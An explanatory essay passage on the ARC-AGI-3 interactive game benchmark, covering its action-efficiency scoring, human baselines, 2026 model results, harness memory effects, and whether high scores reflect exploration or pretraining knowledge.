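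In ORBIT's tests, the prompt tells the model the goal and how to move. But ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games with no stated rules or goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. The prompt for language models is a few sentences long and begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

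The games avoid numbers, letters and familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has several levels, the first an easy introduction and the later ones combining what the player has learned. Each game is therefore a series of related problems, whereas ORBIT uses repeated attempts at one problem.

#### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a player takes to complete each level for the first time, including actions spent finding out what the buttons do. If a typical human needs h actions on level l and the model needs a, then the level's score is

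$$S_l=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap of 115%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The official test stops a model at five times the human number, so a completed level is worth at least 4%. Thinking and failed calls to the model don't count as actions.

The game's score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. A model can't score more than the weighted share of levels it completes. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 1/3. A model that matches the human except for taking twice as many actions on level 1 loses 5 points out of 100. If it does this on level 5 instead, it loses 25. The score therefore penalises exploration from the first action, like return during learning, but much less in the early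 levels.

#### What counts as human

The human figure, h, comes from people who played each game once without preparation. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public took part in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky early choice could then determine the baseline.

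ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people completed each one. In the 25 public games, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and in one game 2 of 14 players succeeded. A score of 100% means being about as efficient as the people who succeed, on every level of every game, so it is well above typical human performance.

The baseline also includes the actions that people used to explore. ARC Prize Foundation estimates the number of these actions separately by comparing the best first attempt with the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the game. A model can therefore score 100% without exploring as well as possible, because it only has to match people who also had to explore.

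### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Every leading model scored below 1% at launch in March 2026. The table shows the best result at launch and later results from the ARC Prize leaderboard, which uses games that the public can't see.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
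| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Smaller and less advanced models are still far behind. Among those released in the autumn, Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at most 5.81%. The benchmark no longer separates the strongest models from each other.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The model wrote itself notes in an invented shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the effect of each control and its planned steps.

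Astra's score also depended heavily on its memory. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games, only the notes that Astra chose to write carried over from one turn to the next, and its best score was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness also kept its hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations, and there its best score was 99.9%. GPT-6's entry in the table matches the second figure. Since the games and the model were the same, this gap shows how much a model can lose by forgetting what it has worked out.

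Some people object that the better harness gives the model outside help. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but objects to software built for the benchmark. The distinction matters because ARC Prize Foundation found that a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another. The harness presumably supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

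### Exploration or knowledge from pretraining?

Astra's lead over people on action counts could come from exploring new games well or from recognising something familiar in them.

#### Evidence for exploration

Nobody tells the models what the games' controls do or how to win, so they have to find out by playing. ARC Prize Foundation tested each level against random play and accepted it only if random play won less than once in 10,000 tries. It also designed the private games to be unlike the public ones.

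Models with extensive pretrained knowledge also failed badly at first, sometimes because of that knowledge. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. They also noticed what a button did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, and kept that theory when it failed on the second.

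Familiarity with old games was therefore not enough, and later models must have improved at something else. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize thinks Claude Opus 5 did better because stronger logical reasoning let it explore and plan more independently.

Exploration without prior knowledge also works poorly. The winner of a 2025 competition on an early version of the games was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture and searched among them. It scored 12.58%.

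#### Evidence for prior knowledge

Austin and colleagues' swapped labels are the clearest evidence that associations from pretraining can override what a model observes. The labels meant nothing in the formal problem, but swapping them changed the scores more than the choice of model did. ORBIT's test games are weaker evidence of learning from scratch than they might seem. Mastermind is well known, so Qwen3 has probably read about how to play it, even though ORBIT didn't train on it. Qwen3 still has to work out the hidden sequence by guessing.

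The concern with ARC-AGI-3 is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with the two earlier versions, which used puzzles on coloured grids. During a test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's correct numbers for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code. The Foundation also warns that a developer could generate many games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. Outsiders can't rule this out from the leaderboard, because they don't know what the leading models were trained on.

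Training on many similar games would be a form of meta-training and a legitimate way to get a high return during learning on games of that kind. The model would still have to explore each new game, but it would start with a good idea of what to look for. Its score would then be weaker evidence of how well it learns unfamiliar tasks, just as AdA's results in XLand are little evidence of how well it would do in worlds with different physics.

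ARC Prize itself cautions that the games have fixed, predictable rules and definite goals. When a rule is predictable, a player can learn what an action does in a given situation by trying it once. The five buttons in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment are harder in this respect because even the best one fails 40% of the time, so a player has to keep testing after a disappointing result. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a model can do that.
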